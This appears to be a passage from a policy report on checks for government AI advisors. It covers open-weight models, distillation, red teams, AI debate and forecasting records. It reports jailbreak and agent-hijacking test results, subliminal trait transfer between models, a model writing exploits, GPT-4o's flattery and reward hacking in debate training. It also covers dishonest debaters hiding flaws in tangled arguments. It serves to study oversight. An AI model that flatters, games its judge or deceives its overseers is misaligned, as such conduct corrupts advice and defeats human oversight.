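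The lag is longer on some harder tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found that GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on narrow cyber tasks but nearly 7 months behind on a simulated attack that required many steps in sequence. CAISI found that the same model, released in June 2026, had the general capabilities of an American model from December 2025.

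The newest figures are more favourable to open models. In December 2026 the engineer Sebastian Raschka compared each open model with the first closed model to reach the same score, and found that the open models lagged by roughly two to six months. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind.

Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform, because developers can tune for them. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and proprietary models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly. An agency with modest hardware faces a wider gap than any of these estimates, because it can't run the best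 open models. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

For most advice, it is tolerable for open models to lag four to seven months behind proprietary ones. A minister can still learn a great deal about pensions or flood defences from an open model that performs as well as the leading proprietary model did several months earlier.

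### When a weaker model can catch a stronger one's mistake

A weaker model can help when the stronger one's mistake isn't caused by a lack of ability, as with Grok's altered instructions or GPT-4o's flattery. Weaker models can also check work that is easier to verify than to produce. For example, they can check whether a law contains the sentence an advisor quoted from it, whether a budget adds up, or whether a program passes its tests.

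Open models are much less useful as a check when judging an answer takes as much skill as producing it. If the evidence about a new virus is subtle enough to mislead the best model, a weaker one will probably be misled too, or will disagree for bad reasons. A deceptive strong model could also choose an argument whose flaw the weaker model cannot find.

Whether the check is worthwhile often depends on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a strong advisor is right on 950 of 1,000 questions. On claims that are easy to verify, a weaker model might flag 60% of the 50 errors and 2% of the correct answers. Officials would investigate 49 answers to find 30 errors. On hard questions of judgement, it might flag only 20% of the errors and 15% of the correct answers. Officials would investigate about 150 answers to find ten errors.

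Comparing a closed model with a fixed open one can also reveal that the closed model has changed, even when the comparison doesn't show which of the two is right. If they usually agree on 80% of each week's new questions and agreement suddenly falls to 65%, either the questions or the closed model has changed, because the open model's weights are the same as before.

Open models will become better checkers as they improve, but they may also become less independent of the proprietary models they check. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that the more accurate models are, the more their mistakes overlap.

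### Distillation and shared ancestry

One reason models share mistakes is distillation, in which one model, the student, is trained on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities at much lower cost, but it can also pick up the teacher's errors. A buyer who knows only a model's name, owner and country cannot tell whether it was trained this way.

Some developers go further and start from another company's weights. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which received government money and was Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, uses DeepSeek V3 as its base. People discovered this by reading its configuration files. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. A Japanese official who checked Rakuten's answers against DeepSeek's would be comparing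 two closely related models.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered a stranger link between related models, which they called subliminal learning. As Nief and colleagues describe the method, the researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then train a student model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before training. The effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but with a small Qwen model it did so for only four animals.

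The 2025 results hold only when the teacher and student share a base model, meaning the same model before any fine-tuning (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026). *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which is that training adjusts the student's parameters to make it more likely to produce the teacher's numbers. If both models started from the same parameters, that adjustment also moves the student towards the teacher's other traits.

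*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the condition. Its researchers trained OLMo on numbers generated by Qwen and Qwen on numbers generated by OLMo, and neither model's liking for cats, dogs or tigers rose noticeably. Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer between unrelated models. When the teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did, and the median rise in probability among them was 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

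Most of these models have 160 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GLM-5.2, so the percentages may not hold for a commercial advisor. The developers of Pythia and OLMo had published models that differed only in starting weights or training data, so Tang and colleagues could vary each separately, which no outsider could do with ChatGPT.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained every parameter. It also depended on the instructions the model was given. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of answers when given the instructions it had seen in training, but in only 13% without those instructions. Tang and colleagues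 found the effect when training every parameter, though in a much smaller model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves tests on closed frontier models, and on distillation between different models, to future work.

Number lists are an extreme test, and real distillation uses ordinary text, which can carry much more. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through text that researchers had filtered, so removing objectionable sentences from the training data doesn't guarantee that the new model won't pick up a trait. An office that picks a second advisor should therefore ask which base model it comes from and whose outputs its developer used to train it.

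But distillation doesn't transfer everything. When researchers asked a DeepSeek model about the detention of Uyghurs, it denied there was any evidence of camps. A model distilled from it said the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

### The 2026 dispute over copied models

In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models. @IT reports that the White House also hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. In November, a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models", and that American firms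 were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

Chinese state media reject the charge of illegal distillation. Global Times' *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* treats it as part of a campaign to frighten companies away from Chinese products. The American blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, takes a middle position, calling Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled". American developers complain of breached terms of service rather than copyright infringement, because the law on who owns a model's outputs and weights is unsettled.

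If the American accusation is correct and Chinese open models were distilled from Claude or ChatGPT, meaning trained on their outputs, then they are a less independent check on those models than their ownership suggests. A government that consults both may get the same error from each. Outsiders can't determine whether distillation happened while the training data stays secret. Even a strong overlap in errors would not prove it, since the models could have learned the same errors from shared web data.

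### Political slant and security

The best-known official tests come from CAISI, which evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Its results were damning:

- AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task.
- With a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safeguards, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. American models answered 8%.
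- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American ones did.

In December, CAISI reported that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

Security has since improved in at least one model. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, though new attacks that CAISI developed succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models. In ten test tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop software exploits. CAISI did not test the model's political slant.

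CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and its testing has a political purpose. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This political purpose makes independent tests more valuable, though it doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong. CAISI publishes enough detail for others to repeat some of them.

In October 2026 the testing company Vals AI asked models from several countries hundreds of sensitive questions about China. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that a model's nationality did not fully predict its answers. One version of GLM, a Chinese model, said plainly that China violates human rights, while some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives. Most models, including American ones, favoured China more when asked in Simplified Chinese than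 in English, though the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model it was working for a company in the United States generally made it less favourable to China. When models had to answer yes or no, the results also changed, and more models reasoned about what was expected of them.

A single slant score is therefore a poor guide for buyers, who should test a model in the language, format and setting where they will use it. Ozerov also found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions and often endorse the official position instead. For someone taking advice, this is worse than a refusal, because a user who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere.

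People who have a model's weights can retrain it to change its slant. The American laboratory Nous Research retrained a Qwen model on about 53 million tokens (word fragments), a tiny amount compared with its original training. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reports that, by the lab's own evaluation, this cut the share of answers containing propaganda from 22% to 1%. Ozerov's tests of such retrained models also found less slant, but the original slant sometimes reappeared.

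### The argument over open release

Easy retraining also helps people who want to misuse open models. Nous Research said that an open model's values are "only ever one fine-tune away", and fine-tuning can change its safeguards just as easily. CAISI notes that people who run an open model themselves can remove its refusals altogether. Anthropic has long argued that open models lack protection against misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

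Evidence of the cyber risk is now fairly concrete. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Developers can't take back a model's weights once they have published them. If OpenAI had published the weights of its flattering version of GPT-4o, copies might still be in use. The same would be true of a model with a more dangerous flaw.

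American critics also worry about dependence on China. The congressional report compares Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later paid to remove it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) calls for restrictions on Chinese models, but also for measurable standards on hijacking, hidden backdoors and political alignment that would apply to any model, open or closed. These standards are the critics' most useful proposal for advisors, because a closed American model can have backdoors and biases too.

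Advocates reply that keeping models closed concentrates power over advice in a few companies. Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders need capable models too, and that a closed model's safeguards can fail the people they are supposed to protect. When the US government threatened restrictions, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter opposing limits on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. Google and OpenAI signed on the second day, while Anthropic was not among the initial signatories. Many signatories profit from open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Advocates also argue that the practical obstacles to making a biological or nuclear weapon are far greater than the difficulty of getting instructions. That argument is much weaker for malware, which can be made without a laboratory.

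Open models can serve as a check on AI advice even if developers delay releasing the most dangerous systems. People can still use a model six months behind the frontier to expose a tampered system prompt, keep a hospital running during an outage or rerun a decision they dispute. Developers could release a new model's weights after defenders have used it to repair the weaknesses it can exploit. The delay would weaken oversight only slightly, though defenders would depend on closed suppliers in the meantime.

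Governments could also require suppliers to deposit a sealed copy of a closed model's weights with an independent body. This would preserve a fixed version of the model, keep it accessible and allow some inspection without giving criminals the weights. But citizens and researchers would have to trust the body that held the copy, and the copy would not help a country that the supplier's government had cut off.

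### Paying for public models

Open models can be widely used without earning much revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, but in mid-2025 closed suppliers took 96% of the revenue there. Most companies that release weights fund the work through another business. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Alibaba and Google want customers for their cloud services. China supports its developers through an $8 billion state fund, among other channels. Any of these sponsors can stop funding open models when its interests change.

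A public model such as Apertus doesn't depend on a company's strategy, but it still needs continued funding. A grant can pay to train one version, but a public advisor also needs chips to serve its users, staff to fix faults, and new versions often enough to keep it from falling too far behind closed models. Building on Qwen or DeepSeek, as Singapore and Japan have done, is cheaper but gives up much of the independence that justified paying for a public model. Countries could share the cost of a fully open model. It would not have to be the best available, but its sponsors would need to commit to many years of funding before public services came to depend on it.

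Open models protect best against loss of access, if someone has downloaded the weights and can run them. They also make manipulation by a closed model's owner easier to detect, and they prevent a developer from silently changing a copy that somebody else holds. They help against shared error only to the extent that their mistakes differ from those of closed models, and distillation and training on the same web data make those mistakes more alike. Outsiders can tamper with open models more easily than with closed ones by circulating altered copies, so users have to verify what they download. Researchers can search an open model's internals for signs of deliberate deception, but no one can yet certify that there is none. A society that wants the protections of open models has to accept that criminals get the same weights, that a bad release cannot be withdrawn, and that a public alternative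 needs money every year.

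## Official critics, red teams and debates between AI systems

An advisory red team is a group assigned to look for flaws in a recommendation before anyone acts on it. A second advisor or an open model gives officials something to compare the recommendation with, but is not assigned to criticize it. Intelligence services have kept official critics for half a century, with mixed results. Researchers now hope that AI systems can do part of this work by arguing against one another.

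### What a red team needs

Suppose a transport ministry's AI advisor recommends inspecting older road bridges every four years instead of every two and spending the savings on repairs. The law lists safety inspections among the decisions that must go to a red team, so the minister can't avoid criticism by skipping the review. The team has four weeks to review the recommendation.

The red team gets everything the advisor had, including the exact question the ministry asked, and can rerun the advisor with one fact changed. It finds that the inspection records leave out bridges that closed for emergency repairs, so the advisor had judged the risk only from bridges that stayed open. The team also says how to test its objection. If long gaps between inspections are dangerous, bridges that inspectors reached late in the past should have had more serious faults than those they reached on time.

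Parliament sets the team's budget several years ahead so that an annoyed ministry can't cut it. The team may publish its objections after removing any secrets, and the minister must answer the main ones in writing before the new rule takes effect. The team has no veto, so the minister can still reject every objection. But if a bridge later collapses, anyone can read the objections the minister had seen, so blindly following the AI advisor is no longer safe for the minister's career.

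A red team deliberately takes one side, so how well it works depends a lot on who its members are. The custodian in George's system of multiple advocacy instead keeps the contest between advocates fair.

### Team B, 1976

In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders, wanted an alternative review of the CIA's estimates of the Soviet Union. George H. W. Bush, the agency's new director, authorised it. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* describes the review's three panels, which examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, the effect of Soviet air defences on American bombers, and the Soviet Union's intentions. The panel on intentions caused most of the controversy, and its work became known as the Team B report.

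The historian Richard Pipes led that panel. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those present, and notes that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. All were known for hawkish views. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes Paul Warnke, an American arms-control official, complaining that the panel consisted entirely of "individuals who made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". Warnke accepted that outside experts might usefully check estimates of weapons, but he thought it plainly impractical to expect the same from an "independent" analysis of another country's aims.

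His distinction is useful to anyone setting up a red team. Tests can eventually show who was right about a missile's accuracy, but a judgement about what the Kremlin wanted depends much more on what the judges already believed. Choosing the members of a panel on that kind of question therefore nearly determines its answer.

A slanted panel can still find real faults. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a review from the agency's files, calls the charge that intelligence had consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic". But it judges the panel's central protest, that the agencies made too little effort to understand the thinking behind Soviet military policy, "close to the mark". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), a sympathetic account, identifies faults including rivalry between agencies and a habit of looking at each Soviet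 weapons programme in isolation. An agency could have corrected both of these without accepting any of the panel's beliefs about Moscow.

The dispute continued after the exercise ended. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) includes separate views from senators, including Gary Hart and Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The one-off panel of like-minded critics gave Washington a second strong opinion but did little to help readers decide between the two. A permanent team whose members disagreed with each other and whose past objections were on record would have been easier to judge.

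### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

In 1973 Israeli military intelligence misread President Anwar Sadat's intentions, and Egypt's attack on Yom Kippur surprised Israel. In 1974, on the advice of an investigating committee, military intelligence created a permanent Department of Control to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches, according to Al Majalla. Israelis often call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turned out to be true.

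On 7 October 2023 Hamas surprised Israel again. The broadcaster Channel 12 reported that the head of the army's Devil's Advocate Unit had warned four times in the preceding three weeks that Hamas might soon start a confrontation (Times of Israel, *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*). Two of the warnings were letters to all senior decision-makers in the army and the government. If the report is accurate, the unit did its job and its warnings reached the right people, but they didn't change the outcome.

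More junior people, who had not been assigned to act as critics, had also given warnings. Lawfare describes a young non-commissioned officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and soldiers. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes an e-mail in which a Sergeant "V" of the signals intelligence unit 8200 told senior officers that it was time to warn the nation. A lieutenant colonel answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

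The Cipher Brief blames a hierarchy that showed little respect for women and junior staff and encouraged people to suppress dissent. It also criticises staff warnings for passing on single reports without context. Team B's sympathisers make a similar complaint about American analysts, who they say looked at Soviet weapons one at a time. A former head of the devil's-advocate unit told The Cipher Brief that a strategic warning has to draw on all sources, not on selected raw reports.

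The evidence is still limited. CTC Sentinel (2024) expects many of the facts to stay classified for decades, and notes that early claims that Israeli intelligence had received no warning turned out to be false. In hindsight, people also focus on the warnings that came true, so judging the unit fairly would require counting those that did not.

Still, the reported sequence shows that the design lacked a way to make a senior officer explain in writing why the warning was wrong. The unit had a mandate and access to the leadership, and the sergeant had the evidence and the conviction, but neither could demand a written explanation. Having to write one might not have changed anyone's mind, but an officer would have found it hard to sign a reply that said "it sounds imaginary."

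### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Laboratory experiments give some support for appointing official critics. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people made better decisions when they received a devil's advocate's critique than when they had only an expert's recommendation. But in 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that assigned devil's advocates were less useful than people who really held the minority view.

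Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, summarise why assigning someone to be devil's advocate disappoints. The advocate often has no real disagreement to express, risks being shunned for challenging powerful colleagues, and can't speak for people whose doubts nobody has heard.

An AI told to object has no career to lose, but that solves only one of these problems. It is still an assigned advocate, and everyone involved knows it would have argued against the opposite recommendation just as readily. A differently trained model that receives the recommendation with no instruction to oppose it would be closer to a sincere dissenter. Its disagreement would carry some information, because it could have agreed.

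### AI devil's advocates in group decisions

Lee and colleagues tested AI dissent on 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" who was in the minority. In one version, the AI posted its own counterarguments after every eight turns, usually as questions. This relaxed the atmosphere and left participants more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which the AI rephrased and posted as its own idea. Juniors took part more in this version but were less satisfied and felt less safe, though the researchers had expected the disguise to make them feel safer.

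The experiment is small, with one junior in each group, but its result matters for any office that wants to use a chatbot to pass on what junior staff are afraid to say. If Sergeant V's warning had arrived as one more automated counterargument, senior officers would have found it even easier to dismiss.

In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said they felt less isolated with an AI devil's advocate in the discussion: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another said that if the outcome was going to be the same, it was better to save the energy. The researchers suggest that moderate challenge improves decisions and makes groups want more of it, but that too much tires people until they stop using the system.

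The best evidence on accuracy comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person knew some facts the others did not, and each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the right one only by pooling what its members knew. In two thirds of the groups, an AI system followed the chat without knowing which candidate was best. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too early.

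Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) agreed on the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did (57%), whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The gain is large, given that the AI knew less than the people it was helping. But the researchers did not test the devil's advocate separately, so the summaries or the nudges may account for most of it. They also counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and the groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the gain may therefore be extra agreement among people already close to the answer.

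### How AI systems debate before a judge

A minister who can't follow the evidence about bridges also can't tell whether a critic's objection is any good. AI debate is a proposal for this situation. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A typical debate goes as follows:

1. Two equally capable AI systems take opposing answers to a question.
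2. Each writes an argument without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads the other's argument and attacks its weakest step. Over several rounds, the dispute narrows to a point small enough for a non-expert to check.
4. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. If developers are using the debate for training, the winner gets the reward, so over time both systems should learn to make claims that survive attack.

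Debate between AI systems rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) proposes giving parliaments AI advisors that debate one another and deliver dissenting opinions. The argument is conceptual, and it relies on ordinary deliberation and voting to catch many of the advisors' mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results published in 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found that, without such a hidden text, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered the question directly. Politicians are often in the position of Khan's judges, because their advisors have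 read files that they have not.

### Newer experiments with human and AI judges

Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

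So debate helped people correct their mistakes, while a lone advocate did not. But these judges were still wrong more than four times in ten, and random guessing between the two options would be wrong five times in ten. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. Some judges also assessed a related claim that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy on it rose from 51% to 58%, but this could easily have been chance.

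AI judges gained much less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but seems to have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. When several similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, while the opposite was true in mixed panels. A government that automates the judging to save time may therefore lose most of the benefit of debate, especially if its panel consists of copies of one model.

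*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the uneven results. In its version of debate, one system proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic is free to agree or disagree. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges' rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairings the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarise and checked the answer far less often once the critic had spoken.

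Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say, but the pattern resembles the shirking that Sagan feared among guards. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added nothing measurable and that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. This helps an office with limited time, because one critique from a model that was free to agree takes much less time than a tournament.

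Debate may help more when developers use it in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Trained alone, the stronger model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter the users who rated it. Training a critic alongside it largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7% against 72.6% without), but it no longer declined as training went on.

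This worked only because the team limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The limit also excludes some sound objections that need more than 150 words.

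In both Carro's and Kenton's experiments, the debaters were copies of the same model. When such debaters share a mistake, neither is likely to challenge it.

### Arguments too tangled to check

Debate can fail when a dishonest system makes an argument so long and complex that its opponent can't find the flaw in reasonable time, despite knowing there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a budget forecast might depend on 400 small assumptions, one of which is false. If the opponent can't identify it, the judge hears a precise-sounding argument answered only by a vague claim that it contains an error.

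Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a rule that makes some of these arguments lose. In their example, an AI called Alice claims that most published papers in a field support a statistical assumption, and another called Bob tries to catch her out. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support it. If the overall claim is false, fewer than half really do, so she must be lying about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from those she listed as supportive. His chance of picking a false one is at least

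(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Ten such picks would expose her about 94% of the time, however many papers there are.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption. A single false entry would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, he can win instead by showing that her argument would fail if one small piece were wrong. Alice therefore needs arguments that can survive a few errors.

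Each paper can become the subject of a further debate. If Bob has a one in four chance at every level, his chance of reaching a false claim three levels down is 1/64, so about 190 repetitions would find one 95% of the time. With 99 sub-claims at each level, a full check would cover about 970,000 claims. Li and colleagues prove that, under the rule, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. An earlier method, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed this only on average and under weaker conditions.

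The proof assumes that people reliably answer the small questions at the end, and persuasive systems make that assumption less safe. The rule that arguments must be robust also excludes some true conclusions. A warning of an attack may depend on one intercepted message, and a prosecution on one fingerprint. Alice would lose those debates even when she was right, because she could not make her case robust. Demanding robust arguments is often sensible for a policy that will affect millions of people, but it could be disastrous for an early warning.

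### AI persuaders against human experts

Every kind of official critic relies on the better argument tending to win. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, gives reason to doubt this when one side is an AI system. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, they rated their agreement with a political position out of 100 before and after talking to a human or an AI persuader.

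The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. The debaters still lost after studying the AI system that had beaten them. AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a test with real money, canvassers raised donations to Save the Children by about 7 pence out of a possible £1, and an AI system raised them by 21 pence.

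The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but under the limits it made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader had told them something false.

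No opponent answered the AI in these conversations, so they resemble an official alone with a chatbot more than a debate. The participants were also survey respondents, not ministers with staff. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again after five to ten months, but a minister usually decides within days, well before the effect wears off.

A human red team that argues in writing against an AI advisor should therefore expect to lose some arguments even when it has the better case. It can use AI systems to match the advisor's volume, or the rules can limit how much both sides write. Word limits kept Kenton's critic honest, and limits removed the persuasion gap that Hackenburg found, which suggests that limiting both sides would help. A ministry could cap each side at one page and five claims, require a source for each claim, and give its staff time to check them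 all.

### Auditing the developer

A red team checks whether one recommendation is sound, while an auditor of the developer checks whether the developer and its system deserve trust. These checks need different evidence. The bridge team could have found the missing records without knowing how the developer trained the advisor, but studying bridges would not reveal that an employee had changed the advisor's standing instructions the night before.

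Government institutes do some of this work, though governments choose what the institutes look for. The American CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models for dangerous abilities and security weaknesses. Five of the eight researchers on the persuasion study list the British institute as an affiliation. Few ministries could run an experiment of that size to learn how persuasive their own AI advisor is.

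An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices and can follow changes as they happen. An evaluator with access to the log of Grok's system prompt could have seen the instruction about South Africa before the public did. One at OpenAI could have asked why expert testers' unease about GPT-4o had not delayed its launch. Bank supervisors station examiners in large banks for similar reasons, and they know that examiners may adopt the bank's point of view. An embedded evaluator needs an outside employer, a fixed term and the right to report without the company's permission.

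Legislation so far requires less than an independent audit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and document the results, but developers may do the testing themselves. These requirements concern severe risks from the models, so an AI advisor could meet them and still give poor advice on ordinary questions.

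### Delay, ritual and manufactured doubt

Four weeks of criticism is reasonable for a rule that will last for years, but in the first days of a pandemic, waiting that long could cause more deaths than the mistake the criticism would prevent. In an emergency, a ministry can act first and have the red team criticize the decision while officials can still reverse it.

Objections lose their value when they become routine. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack in any given month. A unit whose duty is to disagree warns before 90% of attacks, but also in 50% of quiet months. Its warning raises the chance of an attack to only 1.8%. A warning from a sincere dissenter, who warns before 40% of attacks but in only 2% of quiet months, raises it to 17%. Commanders who learn to ignore the official critic are therefore being sensible most of the time. A red team avoids this problem by being free to report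 that it found nothing serious, and by often doing so.

Because AI criticism costs little to produce, it also makes it easy to create unjustified doubt. Suppose each false objection independently has a 5% chance of looking serious to a busy minister. The chance that at least one looks serious is 23% with five objections and 87% with forty. A company that wants to stop a safety rule could have AI write forty in a morning. Limiting the number of objections helps, as does keeping a public record of which past ones turned out to be right.

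Whoever appoints the critics can bias the criticism through that choice. Team B's critics came from one school of thought. A ministry could also weaken the criticism it receives by choosing a timid team, or by accepting a free red-teaming tool from the company that sells it the AI advisor. That tool would probably have the same blind spots as the advisor, even if nobody intended it to.

Official critics are most useful against errors that many advisers share, when the mistake is visible in the evidence and the decision-maker has to answer for ignoring it. A red team can expose manipulation by asking the same question with the interests reversed, but auditors inside the AI company are better placed to find the source of the manipulation and to notice tampering by outsiders. Neither helps if the advice is cut off. Debate between AI systems is one of the few safeguards designed to counter deliberate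 deception, but so far the support for it comes from mathematics problems, short exchanges and proofs that assume the judge is reliable. A government that wants these protections has to pay salaries, accept weeks of delay and keep reading critics who are usually wrong.

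## Public forecasting records

A public forecasting record is a log of dated probability forecasts, which somebody scores once the outcomes are known. The scores help when an AI advisor and its critics disagree, because they show how accurate each has been. For example, a minister who can't follow an argument about epidemics can still compare the two sides' scores.

### From question to published score

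Suppose a statistics office wants to compare three AI advisors on public health. Before anyone makes a forecast, the office must write a question that can have only one answer. It could ask, "Will hospitals in England report more than 5,000 flu patients on any day before 1 March?", whereas "Will flu be bad this winter?" would be too vague. Even with the specific question, the office must also name the publication that will settle it and say what happens if the publisher later revises the figures.

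Each advisor then submits a probability before a deadline. The office logs the date, the model version, the instructions and any files the advisor received. An advisor can submit a new forecast later, but the old one stays in the log. In March, somebody with no stake in the result resolves the question as yes or no, or annuls it if the wording proves ambiguous. The office scores the forecasts and publishes the results by advisor and subject, because an advisor that forecasts elections well may forecast epidemics poorly.

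The dates matter because AI systems know so much about the past. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, casts doubt on several early claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters, because the researchers had used questions that were already settled. A search can turn up an article written after the event, or the model may have read about the event in training. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI points out that asking about events that have not happened yet removes this risk.

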